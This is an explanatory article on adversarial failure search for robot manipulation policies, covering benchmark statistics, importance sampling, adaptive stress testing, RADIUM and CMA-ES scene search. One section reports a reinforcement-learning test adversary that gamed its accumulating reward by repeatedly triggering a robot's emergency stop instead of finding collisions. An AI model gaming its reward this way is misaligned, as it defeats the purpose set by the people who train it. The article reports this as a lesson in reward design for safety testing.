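# Adversarial crash-testing of robot manipulation policies: automated search for states that cause failure

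## What a failure search is and what a success rate leaves out

A robot manipulation policy is a learned program that turns camera images, the robot's state and often a written instruction into motions of an arm and gripper. Developers usually report a policy's quality as a success rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A failure search is an automated procedure that tries to make the policy fail. It runs the policy repeatedly, choosing each new set of conditions based on earlier outcomes. The policy under test (the target policy) stays fixed during the search. Only its surroundings change, such as the position of a bowl, the placement of the camera or the direction of the light.

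Leading policies complete nearly every attempt on the standard simulated benchmarks, yet *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of altered scenes in which such policies fail at least some of the time. (Red-teaming is the deliberate hunt for a system's failures.) Both results can be correct because they measure different things, and the mismatch between them is why failure searches attract interest.

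### The policies

Most policies in this field are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model trained on internet images and text and training it further on robot recordings to output actions. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to start from a vision-language model. The model's billions of parameters can fit large robot datasets, and its earlier training helps the policy follow varied commands and cope with new objects and backgrounds. The paper denotes the policy by $\pi(a_{1:H} \mid o)$, which takes an observation $o$ and returns an "action chunk", a sequence of $H$ future actions.

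Four VLAs come up again and again in tests of this kind:

- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a vision-language model to an "action expert", a network that turns random noise into a chunk of continuous actions over several steps. *π0* (2024) calls this technique flow matching.
- π0-FAST starts from the same base but produces actions as tokens, one after another, the way a language model produces words. Its tokens come from a compression method related to the one in JPEG images, so a few of them describe a whole motion.
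- π0.5 is the successor to π0, again with a flow-matching action expert; *π0.5* (2025) presents it as a model for "open-world generalization", that is, for places outside its training data.
- OpenVLA-OFT is a version of the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA that Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrained to put out a whole chunk in one pass, as continuous numbers.

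### One rollout, from initial state to verdict

These models are usually tested on LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks for a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *LIBERO* (2023) to study lifelong learning, meaning how a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next, and VLA developers later adopted it as a general benchmark. In the ten tasks of one suite, LIBERO-Spatial, the robot has to put a bowl on a plate. Each scene contains two bowls that differ only in location, so the instruction has to say where the right one is, such as next to the plate.

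One attempt at such a task is a rollout (papers also write "episode" or "trial"). It begins with an initial state, which consists of the positions of the robot and the objects and the other settings of the scene. A scene file lists the objects, assigns each a region of the table and states the goal. Liu and colleagues print one such file, for a task with a bowl and a drawer. The bowl always has the same rotation and can stand anywhere in a square five centimetres wide. The cabinet can stand anywhere in a square two centimetres wide. These ranges show how little one initial state may differ from another.

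The policy then receives its first observation. For OpenVLA-OFT in its best-scoring form, this consists of an image of the whole scene, an image from a camera on the robot's wrist, the robot's state and the instruction. The policy returns eight actions of seven numbers each: three to move the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it. The arm carries out all eight before the policy receives new images. If the bowl slips during the second action, the policy cannot respond until the arm has carried out the remaining six. Liu and colleagues originally allowed 600 steps per rollout, which would give an eight-step policy at most 75 observations.

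The verdict comes from a test oracle, the rule or model that decides whether a rollout succeeded. In LIBERO it is a logical condition on the simulator's state, here that the right bowl is on the plate, and the simulation stops as soon as the condition holds. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write the resulting measure for a policy $\pi$ and a task $\mathcal{T}$ as

$$J(\pi;\mathcal{T}) = \mathbb{P}\left[\exists\, t \in \{0,\dots,H\}:\ G(s_t, l) = 1\right],$$

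the probability that at some time $t$ within the limit $H$ (here a number of time steps for the whole rollout) the state $s_t$ satisfies the goal $G$ for the instruction $l$. Everything else about the rollout drops out. A clean placement scores the same as one that sweeps half the table on the way, and a bowl set down a centimetre off the plate scores the same as a gripper that closed on air.

### How many rollouts become a score

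Developers calculate a LIBERO-Spatial score by running 50 rollouts on each of the ten tasks and dividing the number of successes by 500. The rollouts take place under nominal conditions, the benchmark's usual, unmodified ones. Zhao and colleagues measured three of the four policies this way before they started searching for failures. The counts below correspond to the success rates they measured, and the intervals come from applying Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, to those counts.

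| Policy | Successes in 500 | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 492 | 98.4% | 96.9% to 99.2% |
| π0-FAST | 484 | 96.8% | 94.9% to 98.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 481 | 96.2% | 94.1% to 97.6% |

The interval for π0.5's failure rate runs from 0.8% to 3.1%, or from about one failure in 120 attempts to one in 32. That is a wide range for somebody who wants to know how often the robot will drop something, even though most readers would call the test thorough. The evidence for a single task is weaker, since 50 successes in 50 rollouts give an interval for the success rate that reaches down to 93%.

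The formula also assumes that the 500 rollouts are independent draws, which is not quite true. *π_RL* (2025), which describes a method for improving VLAs by reinforcement learning, reports LIBERO scores over "all 500 initial states" of a suite, 50 for each task. Teams that test on this set all use the same starting layouts, so close agreement between their scores is weaker evidence about fresh layouts than it appears, even layouts drawn from the same five-centimetre squares.

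Reporting only the best-scoring version of a policy also biases the result, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Kim and colleagues tested a saved copy of their model every 50,000 training steps and reported the best result of each run. Liu and colleagues had also kept the best copy. If three copies each had a true success rate of 97% and were tested independently on 500 rollouts, the best score would be about 0.6 of a percentage point too high on average. That would hardly matter if the scores being compared were far apart.

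LIBERO in its standard form can now barely separate one good policy from another. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares averages over the four commonly used suites, 40 tasks in all. It lists π0 at 94.1%, π0.5 at 96.9%, the paper's own model at 98.2%, and LingBot-VA, a policy built on a video generator, at 98.5%. The gap between the last two amounts to six rollouts in 2,000. In early 2025, Kim and colleagues could still raise OpenVLA's average from 76.5% to 97.1% with a better training recipe. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, now call the benchmark saturated, and these figures make that hard to dispute.

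High scores would be good news if the test were hard. Zhou and colleagues argue that it is not, and their argument is largely a matter of definitions. They describe a task by its instruction, its visual surroundings, its objects, the starting positions of those objects and its goal. Between training and test, LIBERO changes only the starting positions, by amounts "so subtle as to be visually imperceptible". Singh and Kanjilal make the same complaint about the training data, in which human operators demonstrate each task 50 times in almost the same layout. A policy could do well under these rules by replaying a memorised motion, provided its grip tolerates an error of a few centimetres. Whether a given policy in fact does so is an empirical question, and the nominal score cannot settle it, since a policy that locates the bowl and a policy that remembers where bowls usually stand would both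 get close to 100%. (On perturbed versions of LIBERO, which move objects or change the scene, some scores fall to zero.)

### Tests on physical robots

Tests on a real arm use fewer episodes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that Pertsch and colleagues had used on DROID, a standard set-up of one arm, one gripper and several cameras on a movable table. The procedure has 17 tasks and 44 episodes per policy, or two to three attempts per task, and the paper calls it "representative of typical robot evaluations". If a policy succeeded in 43 of those 44 episodes, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from 88% to 99.6%, so the policy could plausibly fail as often as one time in nine or as rarely as one time in two hundred.

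Other work is on a similar scale. Kim and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT's physical variant on four two-armed tasks, with 10, 10, 12 and 24 trials. *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026) reports 12 further trials for each easy task in a second environment, a table with a blue checkered cloth. Those further trials are a reasonable amount of work for a laboratory, and they cover one alternative setting.

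The reason is the labour involved. For each rollout, someone has to arrange the scene, start the policy, watch until the robot finishes or time runs out, judge the result and reset everything. In Atreya and colleagues' scheme, the evaluator also scores progress from 0 to 100, so that partial completion counts. They ran 4,284 physical rollouts, 612 for each of seven policies, by dividing the work among seven universities. Their pairwise comparisons across many scenes reproduced the ranking from all these rollouts better than the ordinary 44-episode procedure did. More varied scenes therefore helped, but getting them took a network of institutions. Most single laboratories cannot run a search that needs thousands of physical rollouts for one policy, so most of this work happens in simulators.

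### Three failure rates that are easy to confuse

A failure search needs a measure of how bad a given set of conditions is. Let $\theta$ stand for those conditions, written as a list of numbers: the coordinates of each object, the position and angle of the camera, and so on. Zhao and colleagues define the failure rate at $\theta$ as

$$P^{\text{fail}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\zeta \sim \pi,\,\mathcal{E}_c(\theta)}\left[1 - \mathbf{1}^{\text{succ}}(\zeta)\right].$$

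Here $\mathcal{E}_c(\theta)$ is the task with instruction $c$ under conditions $\theta$, and $\zeta$ is the trajectory of one rollout. The indicator $\mathbf{1}^{\text{succ}}(\zeta)$ equals 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails. So $P^{\text{fail}}(\theta)$ is the long-run share of rollouts that fail when the scene is reset to exactly the same conditions each time. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because a policy such as π0.5 generates each chunk of actions from random noise and may move differently each time. In practice, a tester estimates $P^{\text{fail}}(\theta)$ by running the policy $k$ times and counting the failures. With $k = 4$, the estimate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

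From this one function one can form three summaries, and much confusion about robot testing comes from taking one for another:

$$F_{\text{nominal}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_{\text{nominal}}}\left[P^{\text{fail}}(\theta)\right], \qquad F_{\text{use}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_{\text{use}}}\left[P^{\text{fail}}(\theta)\right], \qquad F_{\max} = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} P^{\text{fail}}(\theta).$$

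The nominal failure rate $F_{\text{nominal}}$ is an average over the conditions that the benchmark's designers chose. The failure rate in use, $F_{\text{use}}$, is an average over the conditions the robot will meet in deployment, weighted by how often each occurs. The worst-case failure rate $F_{\max}$ is the highest failure rate for any condition in the search space $\Theta$, the set of conditions that the search may choose from, however rarely that condition occurs.

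A policy's nominal failure rate, worst-case failure rate and failure rate in use can differ widely. In an invented example, a policy fails in 1.6% of rollouts in all ordinary conditions, and in every rollout once somebody has knocked the camera more than ten centimetres out of place. Its nominal failure rate is 1.6%, and its worst-case failure rate is 100% if the search space includes such camera shifts. In a workplace where the camera is out of place for one rollout in a thousand, the failure rate in use is 1.7%. In a workplace where it is out of place for one in five, the rate is 21.3%. The benchmark score and the result of a perfect search would be the same in both workplaces.

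A benchmark estimates $F_{\text{nominal}}$, so π0.5's 98.4% success rate gives an estimate of 1.6%. A failure search that looks for the single worst condition estimates $F_{\max}$ from below, since the worst condition it finds can be no worse than the worst that exists. Many searches also try to return a varied set of failures, which is more useful for repairing the policy. Random sampling from $\Theta$ could in principle find the same failures, but it needs more samples the rarer they are. The robot's owner would most like to know $F_{\text{use}}$, but estimating it with either method also requires an estimate of how often each condition occurs.

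A search that keeps the conditions with the highest measured failure rates also keeps some where the policy failed unusually often by chance. If a condition has a true failure rate of 50%, four rollouts there will all fail with probability one in sixteen. Among 160 such conditions, about ten would show a measured rate of 100%, and a naive search would report these first. Running the policy again in the reported conditions and counting only the new rollouts corrects the estimates, and it takes little compute compared with the search. A search that finds no failures may mean that the policy is robust, but the budget may also have been too small or the optimiser may have got stuck.

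### What a search may change

The worst case over $\Theta$ depends heavily on what $\Theta$ contains. Before the rollout begins, a search may move or turn the objects, change the arm's starting pose, shift or tilt the camera, move the lamp or change its brightness, and recolour the table. It may also change an object's shape, for example by thickening the handle the gripper has to grasp, or change physical properties such as an object's mass or the friction between the fingers and the cup. During the rollout, it may push the arm or slide the object away. Few searches do all of this at once. Zhao and colleagues vary 25 parameters, which cover object positions, camera pose, light position and two colour settings.

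Every such list needs limits, because without them the worst case is trivial. Any policy fails if the bowl is out of the arm's reach. The useful failures are feasible ones, which occur in conditions where the task could still have been done. The meaning of the instruction also sets a limit. If the robot is told to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search moves that bowl to the far end of the table, the instruction no longer describes the bowl and the failure shows nothing about the policy. Zhao and colleagues handle this by shifting such objects back just far enough for the description to hold again.

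They use the policy itself to check feasibility. They keep conditions in which at least one rollout succeeds, which proves that the task can be done there, and discard those in which every rollout fails. This removes impossible conditions, but it also removes harmless-looking scenes in which the policy always fails, which would be the most valuable finds. To keep those scenes, a tester needs other evidence that the task is possible, such as a success by a different policy or a human operator.

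A failure search, as the term is used here, changes the scene to one that a person could in principle build on a table, and keeps the instruction the same. It differs from attacks that alter the pixels of an image before it reaches the policy, or that look for a wording of the instruction that makes the policy fail.

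## Why random testing misses rare failures

Random testing is the simplest alternative to a search. The tester draws initial states from a fixed distribution, runs the policy once from each and counts the failures. Suppose a rollout from a randomly drawn state fails with probability $p$. The first failure then arrives after $1/p$ rollouts on average, and the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ rollouts is

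$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If a policy fails with probability $p$ on each rollout, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent rollouts drops to 5% when $n$ reaches about $3/p$. So $n$ rollouts without a failure show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/n$. For 500 rollouts, that limit is 0.6%. Even if all of RoboArena's 612 physical rollouts per policy had succeeded, they would have ruled out only failure rates above one in 200.

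Suppose a policy fails half the time in 1% of initial states and never fails in the other 99%. Its failure probability is $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$, so it succeeds 99.5% of the time. Random testing needs 200 rollouts on average to find one failure, and about 198 of them start in states where the policy cannot fail. A search restricted to the bad 1% needs two on average. An engineer who wants ten failures, to see what they have in common, needs an average of 2,000 random rollouts or 20 targeted ones.

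A benchmark that reuses the same starting layouts can miss a failure region no matter how many times testers run it. If the region covers 1% of possible layouts and the benchmark stores 50 layouts, originally drawn at random, the chance that none of them lies in the region is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. The policy could then get a perfect score on every run.

Under nominal conditions, current VLAs fail often enough for random testing in simulation to find failures. At π0.5's measured failure rate of $p = 1.6\%$, a simulator produces a failure about every 60 rollouts ($1/p$). Running that many rollouts is harder on a physical robot, where somebody has to reset the table 60 times, and simulators will need more rollouts per failure as policies improve.

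### Failure search as a formal problem

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) formulates failure search as a mathematical problem. Its experiments, run years before anyone tested VLAs, used policies that drove a simulated car and balanced a simulated body. The tester picks an initial state $x$ and runs the policy. The outcome is $C = c(x, Z)$, which equals 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. $Z$ is all the randomness the tester can neither see nor control, such as the noise from which a policy generates its actions. In each round, the search draws a state from a distribution that may depend on the states already tried, and it stops at the first failure. Its efficiency is measured by the expected number of rollouts.

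Let $f(x) = \mathbb{P}(c(x,Z)=1)$ be the probability of failure from state $x$, written $P^{\text{fail}}(\theta)$ above. If the tester knew $f$, the best search would run the policy repeatedly from the state $x^*$ with the highest $f$. No rollout fails with probability above $f(x^*)$, so any search needs at least $1/f(x^*)$ rollouts on average to find a failure, and repeating $x^*$ achieves this minimum. The search is difficult only because the tester has to approximate $f$.

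Running a reliable policy from random states produces too few failures to train a classifier on the outcomes. The classifier needs many failures, but a policy with failure probability $p$ fails only once per $1/p$ rollouts on average. The typical humanoid policy in the study failed once in 110,000 rollouts, after a training run of about 300,000 rollouts.

Earlier versions of the same policy, from partway through its training, fail much more often. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on rollouts of those versions to predict failure from the initial state, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the actions. The training run had already produced these rollouts, so this required no extra data collection.

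To see why this can work, consider a simplified model in which the failure probability of version $v$ from state $x$ is a product, $f(x,v) = g(x)\,h(v)$, where $g$ measures how hard the state is and $h$ how weak the version is. A version that fails 1,000 times as often then provides 1,000 times as many failures to learn $g$ from. The network's estimate of $h$ for the final version may be far off, but this error multiplies every state's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

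The search uses only the ranking. It draws a large batch of states from the usual distribution, scores them all and runs the policy once from the state with the highest score. If the policy succeeds, the search draws a new batch. Scoring a state takes almost no time compared with a rollout. Drawing new batches also keeps the search from getting stuck on one state that the network wrongly scores very high.

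### The driving and humanoid experiments

In the driving task, a policy steers a car in the racing game TORCS. Twelve numbers describe the shape of the track, and touching a wall counts as a failure. In the humanoid task, a simulated body with 21 degrees of freedom must stay standing from a given starting pose. The experimenters took these poses from successful runs of another policy to make sure the task was feasible from each one. The table gives medians over five trained policies, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

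| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing: rollouts to first failure | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Guided search: rollouts to first failure | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |
| Reduction factor | 198 (65 to 250) | 3,100 (2,100 to 3,800) |

The savings in computing time are smaller because the guided search requires training the network first. On the humanoid task, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure. The guided search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of network training, which made it 61 times faster. On the driving task, it was 27 times faster.

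The humanoid fails on average once in 110,000 rollouts, so a tester needs about 330,000 rollouts, more than the whole training run, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. A test a tenth as long as the training would show no falls about three times out of four.

A less compute-intensive method is to rerun the states that caused failures during training. On the humanoid task, this took a median of 10,000 rollouts to find a failure. For one of the five policies it found no failures, because the policy had learned to handle those states while still failing in others.

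Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions from one humanoid training run to see which was most reliable. Even after 500,000 rollouts in total, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Guided testing picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. Later versions were not consistently safer than earlier ones, so the last saved version may not be the best one to deploy.

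### Turning a biased search into a failure rate

A search deliberately oversamples bad states, so the share of its rollouts that fail is no estimate of how often the policy fails in use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each rollout a weight. Let $\rho(x)$ be the density with which states occur in use, and $q(x)$ the density from which the search draws them. Then

$$p = \int \rho(x) f(x)\,dx = \int q(x)\,\frac{\rho(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[w(x)\,C\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{\rho(x)}{q(x)}.$$

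The weighted average $\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(X_i)\,C_i$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of $p$ for any $q$ that gives every state where the policy can fail some chance of selection. In the example with the 1% region, a search that stays inside the region visits it 100 times as often as ordinary use would, so each failure has a weight of 1/100. A hundred rollouts there would produce about 50 failures and an estimate of about 0.5% for $p$, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. Random testing would need about 19,900 rollouts for the same precision.

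Some choices of $q$ are better than others. Since $C$ is 0 or 1, $C^2 = C$, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\int \frac{\rho(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}\,dx - p^2\right).$$

Only the integral depends on $q$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives it a lower limit:

$$\left(\int \rho\sqrt{f}\,dx\right)^2 = \left(\int \frac{\rho\sqrt{f}}{\sqrt{q}}\,\sqrt{q}\,dx\right)^2 \le \int \frac{\rho^2 f}{q}\,dx \cdot \int q\,dx = \int \frac{\rho^2 f}{q}\,dx,$$

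and the two sides are equal when $q$ is proportional to $\rho\sqrt{f}$. The best search thus weights each state by the square root of its failure probability.

The square root makes no difference when outcomes are deterministic, because $f$ is then 0 or 1 everywhere and the best search visits only failing states. When outcomes are random, weighting by $f$ itself sends too few rollouts to states that fail occasionally. Each failure found there counts heavily in the estimate, so the estimate varies greatly depending on whether one turns up. Suppose that, besides the 1% of states that fail half the time, another 10% fail once in 100 rollouts. Weighting by $f$ sends 17% of the rollouts to this second group, while weighting by $\sqrt{f}$ sends 59%. For the same precision, weighting by $f$ needs 2.4 times as many rollouts as weighting by $\sqrt{f}$, and random testing needs 23 times as many.

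Since $f$ is unknown, Uesato and colleagues used the network's prediction in its place. They drew states from $\rho$ and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, this method needed 750 rollouts on the driving task, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 on the humanoid task, compared with 510,000. It therefore reduced the number of rollouts by factors of about 14 and 34, far less than the factors of 198 and 3,100 for finding a single failure. The reduction is smaller because estimating the failure rate requires covering all the regions where failures occur, while a search for one failure can stay in the worst region found so far.

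### When the predictor misleads

The method assumes that the final policy fails in the same kinds of states as its weaker predecessors. If training removed the old failures and introduced a new one, the network will give the new region a low score and the search will rarely sample it. The failure estimate will then be a little too low on nearly every run and far too high on a few. In theory these errors average out, so the estimate is still unbiased, but a tester who runs the search once will probably get a value that is too low.

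Methods that adjust $q$ based on the failures found so far can have the same problem. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates this on a two-dimensional mathematical example with three separate failure regions. An adaptive method can easily miss the third region, which biases its estimate.

A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the states from $\rho$, so that no weight exceeds $1/\varepsilon$. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a "defensive mixture" to certify bounds on rare failure probabilities. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the guided search, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. Both limit the damage when the search overlooks a failure region, but neither finds that region any faster than random testing would.

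A vision-language-action (VLA) model that learns by imitating recorded demonstrations makes no rollouts during training, so it leaves no record of early failures. A tester would have to run earlier checkpoints in a simulator to collect them. VLAs that developers improve by reinforcement learning do leave such a record.

### Adaptive stress testing: looking for likely failures

In many settings an adversary can always force a failure. An oncoming car can swerve into any vehicle at the last moment, however well that vehicle drives. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searched for the failure that is most likely to happen. At each time step an adversary chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's manoeuvre, from a model that assigns it a probability given the current state $s_t$. The goal is

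$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E,$$

where $E$ is the set of failure states. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve this with a suitable reward. The adversary earns $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at every step and a bonus if the run ends in failure. If the run ends without one, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, meaning how far the run was from failing. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the likeliest earns the most. The miss distance tells the search whether it is getting closer, which a plain success or failure cannot do. (Optimisers such as CMA-ES, which recent searches apply to simulated tabletop scenes, also need a graded score.)

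The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of impending collisions and tells them to climb or descend. A failure meant a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These figures are much higher than the system's failure rate because the encounters started from dangerous positions and an adversary steered them from there. With the same computing time, the search clearly outperformed random simulation. Some of the failures it found were far-fetched, such as those in which pilots first did the opposite of what the system advised. In a more useful example, three aircraft were all told to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

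*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied adaptive stress testing to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered likelier failures than the original tree search, with less effort. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. Many less likely failures can still have a higher combined probability. Koren and colleagues also warn that the search can settle on a local optimum and that it needs accurate models of everything in the scene. Such models are hard to build for a robot arm, because someone has to estimate, for example, how likely the camera is to slip by three centimetres.

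In the NASA poster *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino combine the two lines of work. They train an adversary to cause failures, use its behaviour as the distribution $q$, and estimate the overall failure probability by importance sampling.

### RADIUM: following gradients through the simulator

All the searches so far treat the simulator as a sealed box. A differentiable simulator also supplies gradients, which tell the search how the result of a rollout would change if, say, an object moved slightly to the left. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, use these gradients to find failures. They describe the conditions by a vector $\phi$ with a prior density $p_0(\phi)$, and they measure how badly a rollout went by a continuous cost $J(\phi)$, which counts as a failure above a threshold $J^*$. RADIUM then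 draws conditions from

$$p_{\text{failure}}(\phi) \propto p_0(\phi)\, e^{-[J^* - J(\phi)]_+},$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ is roughly the positive part of its argument. Conditions score well if they are both likely and costly. This resembles the aim of adaptive stress testing, but the output is a varied sample of failures instead of the single likeliest one.

Each step moves $\phi$ slightly up the gradient of $\log p_{\text{failure}}$ and adds random noise. A rule then accepts or rejects the move so that the samples follow the distribution. The search begins with $p_0$ alone and gradually adds the failure term, which helps keep it from concentrating around the first failure it finds. RADIUM alternates this search with a repair stage that adjusts the policy to handle the failures found so far.

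Two of the test tasks involve grasping. A robot has to locate a box or a mug in a depth image while another object stands nearby, and only four numbers describe the scene. Full manipulation is harder for this method because the proof that gradients speed up the search requires the cost function to change smoothly with the conditions. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not hold when rigid bodies touch. For example, when a gripper closes on a mug, a millimetre can determine whether a finger goes through the handle or hits it. Camera images have a similar problem when one object hides another. RADIUM has a gradient-free variant for simulators without usable gradients.

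The main hardware test used a car at one-tenth scale. The original policy failed in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and the repaired policy in 1 of 20 (5%), which is weak evidence on its own that the repair helped (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.18). The failure found in simulation did occur on the real car, but the simulator clearly underestimated how often the car would fail. The original policy's failure rate was 4.4% in simulation, well below the 95% interval of 11% to 47% from the real trials.

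### An adversary that gamed its reward

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) tested the controller of a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. In a simulator, a reinforcement-learning algorithm controlled a human worker's walking speed and turning rate and searched for ways to make the robot hit the worker. The worker and robot started face to face, at right angles, or with the robot behind the worker. The robot had either no laser scanner or one that triggered an emergency stop when anything came within 1.25 or 2 metres. Collisions did not count if the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

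One variant of the adversary collected reward at every time step, with a small amount for being near the moving robot and a large amount for a collision. The other received only the highest risk score of the run as its reward. This second variant caused more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 configurations, and the first did so in 19. It is unclear what the 27 configurations are. The paper multiplies three starting positions, three scanner settings and three algorithms, but the algorithms are what it compares. The total could also come from nine settings with three random seeds each.

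The variant with accumulating reward often learned to avoid collisions. The worker stepped in front of the robot, set off the emergency stop, stepped back until the robot restarted, and repeated this until time ran out, because many moments of moderate risk added up to a high reward. Rewarding only the highest risk removed this behaviour and cut the average running time by 19% to 61%, depending on the setting. Adversaries trained against manipulation policies can also learn to avoid causing failures if they are rewarded for near misses.

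Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into nine types by direction, speed and the state of the controller. The better variant found more types than random behaviour in four of the nine settings and fewer in one. Its advantage came mostly from finding the same types more often.

### Estimating the failure rate of a VLA on a physical arm

Researchers have since used importance sampling to test manipulation policies on real hardware. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on an AgileX Piper arm that had to put a banana on a plate. They trained a small network on 99 labelled rollouts to predict failure from object positions in the first camera image. They then used the network to choose 50 test scenes, favouring those with a higher predicted risk of failure, and weighted the outcomes as described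 above. Ordinary rollouts failed often enough to train the network, so they did not need weaker versions of the policy.

He and colleagues estimate the failure rate at 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. An unweighted test would need roughly 140 trials to produce an interval that narrow. Weighting reduces the number of trials by a useful amount for a laboratory, but by a much smaller factor than in the humanoid experiment, because one rollout in nine fails even without weighting. In the same study, a simulated four-legged robot had a failure rate of about one in 2,800, and the team ran about 120,000 weighted rollouts for it.

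The banana estimate is also less reliable than its interval suggests. The 50 trials were weighted so unevenly that they were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones, by a standard measure (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). One more failure in a scene with a weight of 5 would raise the estimate by ten percentage points.

He and colleagues then trained a specialist policy for risky scenes, and they estimate that the combined system fails 3.7% of the time. The same network picked the specialist's training scenes, selects which of the two policies to use at the start of each rollout, and helped pick the test scenes. If it wrongly rates a kind of scene as safe, such scenes would get little extra training, usually go to the original policy, and rarely appear in the test. The published intervals don't account for error in the network.

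## Searching scene layouts, cameras and lighting in simulation

LIBERO's simulator stores a scene as a list of numbers, so a program can move a bowl, tilt a camera or shift a lamp and rerun the policy without anyone rearranging a physical scene. The hard part is choosing which numbers to try next. Two recent searches for VLA failures, Eva-VLA and Q-DEG, use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) to choose them. CMA-ES needs only a score for each scene it proposes, not gradients or rollouts from earlier versions of the policy.

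### CMA-ES on the position of a bowl

CMA-ES draws its proposals from a Gaussian distribution. After each batch, it shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the proposals that scored best. As Hansen sets out in *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), each generation consists of $\lambda$ candidates

$$x_k \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1,\dots,\lambda,$$

where $m$ is the centre of the distribution, $\sigma$ its overall step size and $C$ a covariance matrix that describes its shape.

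Suppose a search can move a bowl $x$ centimetres to the right and $y$ centimetres away from the robot. In this invented example, the policy fails more often the closer the bowl is to (6, 4). The search starts at the bowl's usual position, $m = (0, 0)$, with $\sigma = 2$ and a circular cloud, so $C$ is the identity matrix. Hansen's default number of candidates for $n$ parameters is $\lambda = 4 + \lfloor 3 \ln n \rfloor$, which gives six for two parameters. The simulator runs the policy with the bowl at each of the six positions, and CMA-ES sorts the positions by failure rate.

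| Position (cm) | Rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2.1) | 1 | 0.64 |
| (2.8, −0.4) | 2 | 0.28 |
| (0.3, 1.2) | 3 | 0.08 |
| (−2.0, 0.6) | 4 | 0 |
| (−0.7, −1.9) | 5 | 0 |
| (−1.4, −2.6) | 6 | 0 |

The new centre is the weighted average of the three best positions, (1.8, 1.3), which is already closer to the bad spot. The shape changes next. With $y_i = (x_i - m)/\sigma$ for the step from the old centre to the candidate of rank $i$, a simplified version of the update is

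$$C \leftarrow (1-c)\,C + c\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, y_i y_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

(Hansen's full version also gives the bad candidates negative weights and uses the recent path of the centre.) With $c = 0.2$, the cloud becomes about 10% longer than it is wide, and its long axis points to the upper right, so the next generation will contain more candidates in that direction.

The step size $\sigma$ grows if the centre's successive moves over several generations point the same way, and shrinks if they cancel out. In the example, the cloud should travel towards (6, 4) in growing steps and then contract around it.

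CMA-ES uses the scores only to rank candidates, so failure rates of 90%, 50% and 10% have the same effect as 12%, 11% and 10%. This makes it robust on rugged problems, where a millimetre's difference can turn a success into a failure, but any error in the ranking misdirects the search.

### The trouble with a few pass-or-fail rollouts

Such errors are common when each candidate gets only a few rollouts. Suppose a policy's true failure rate is 50% at one bowl position and 30% at another, and it is run four times at each. The harder position will show more failures only about 60% of the time. The two will tie about a quarter of the time, and the easier position will show more failures about a sixth of the time.

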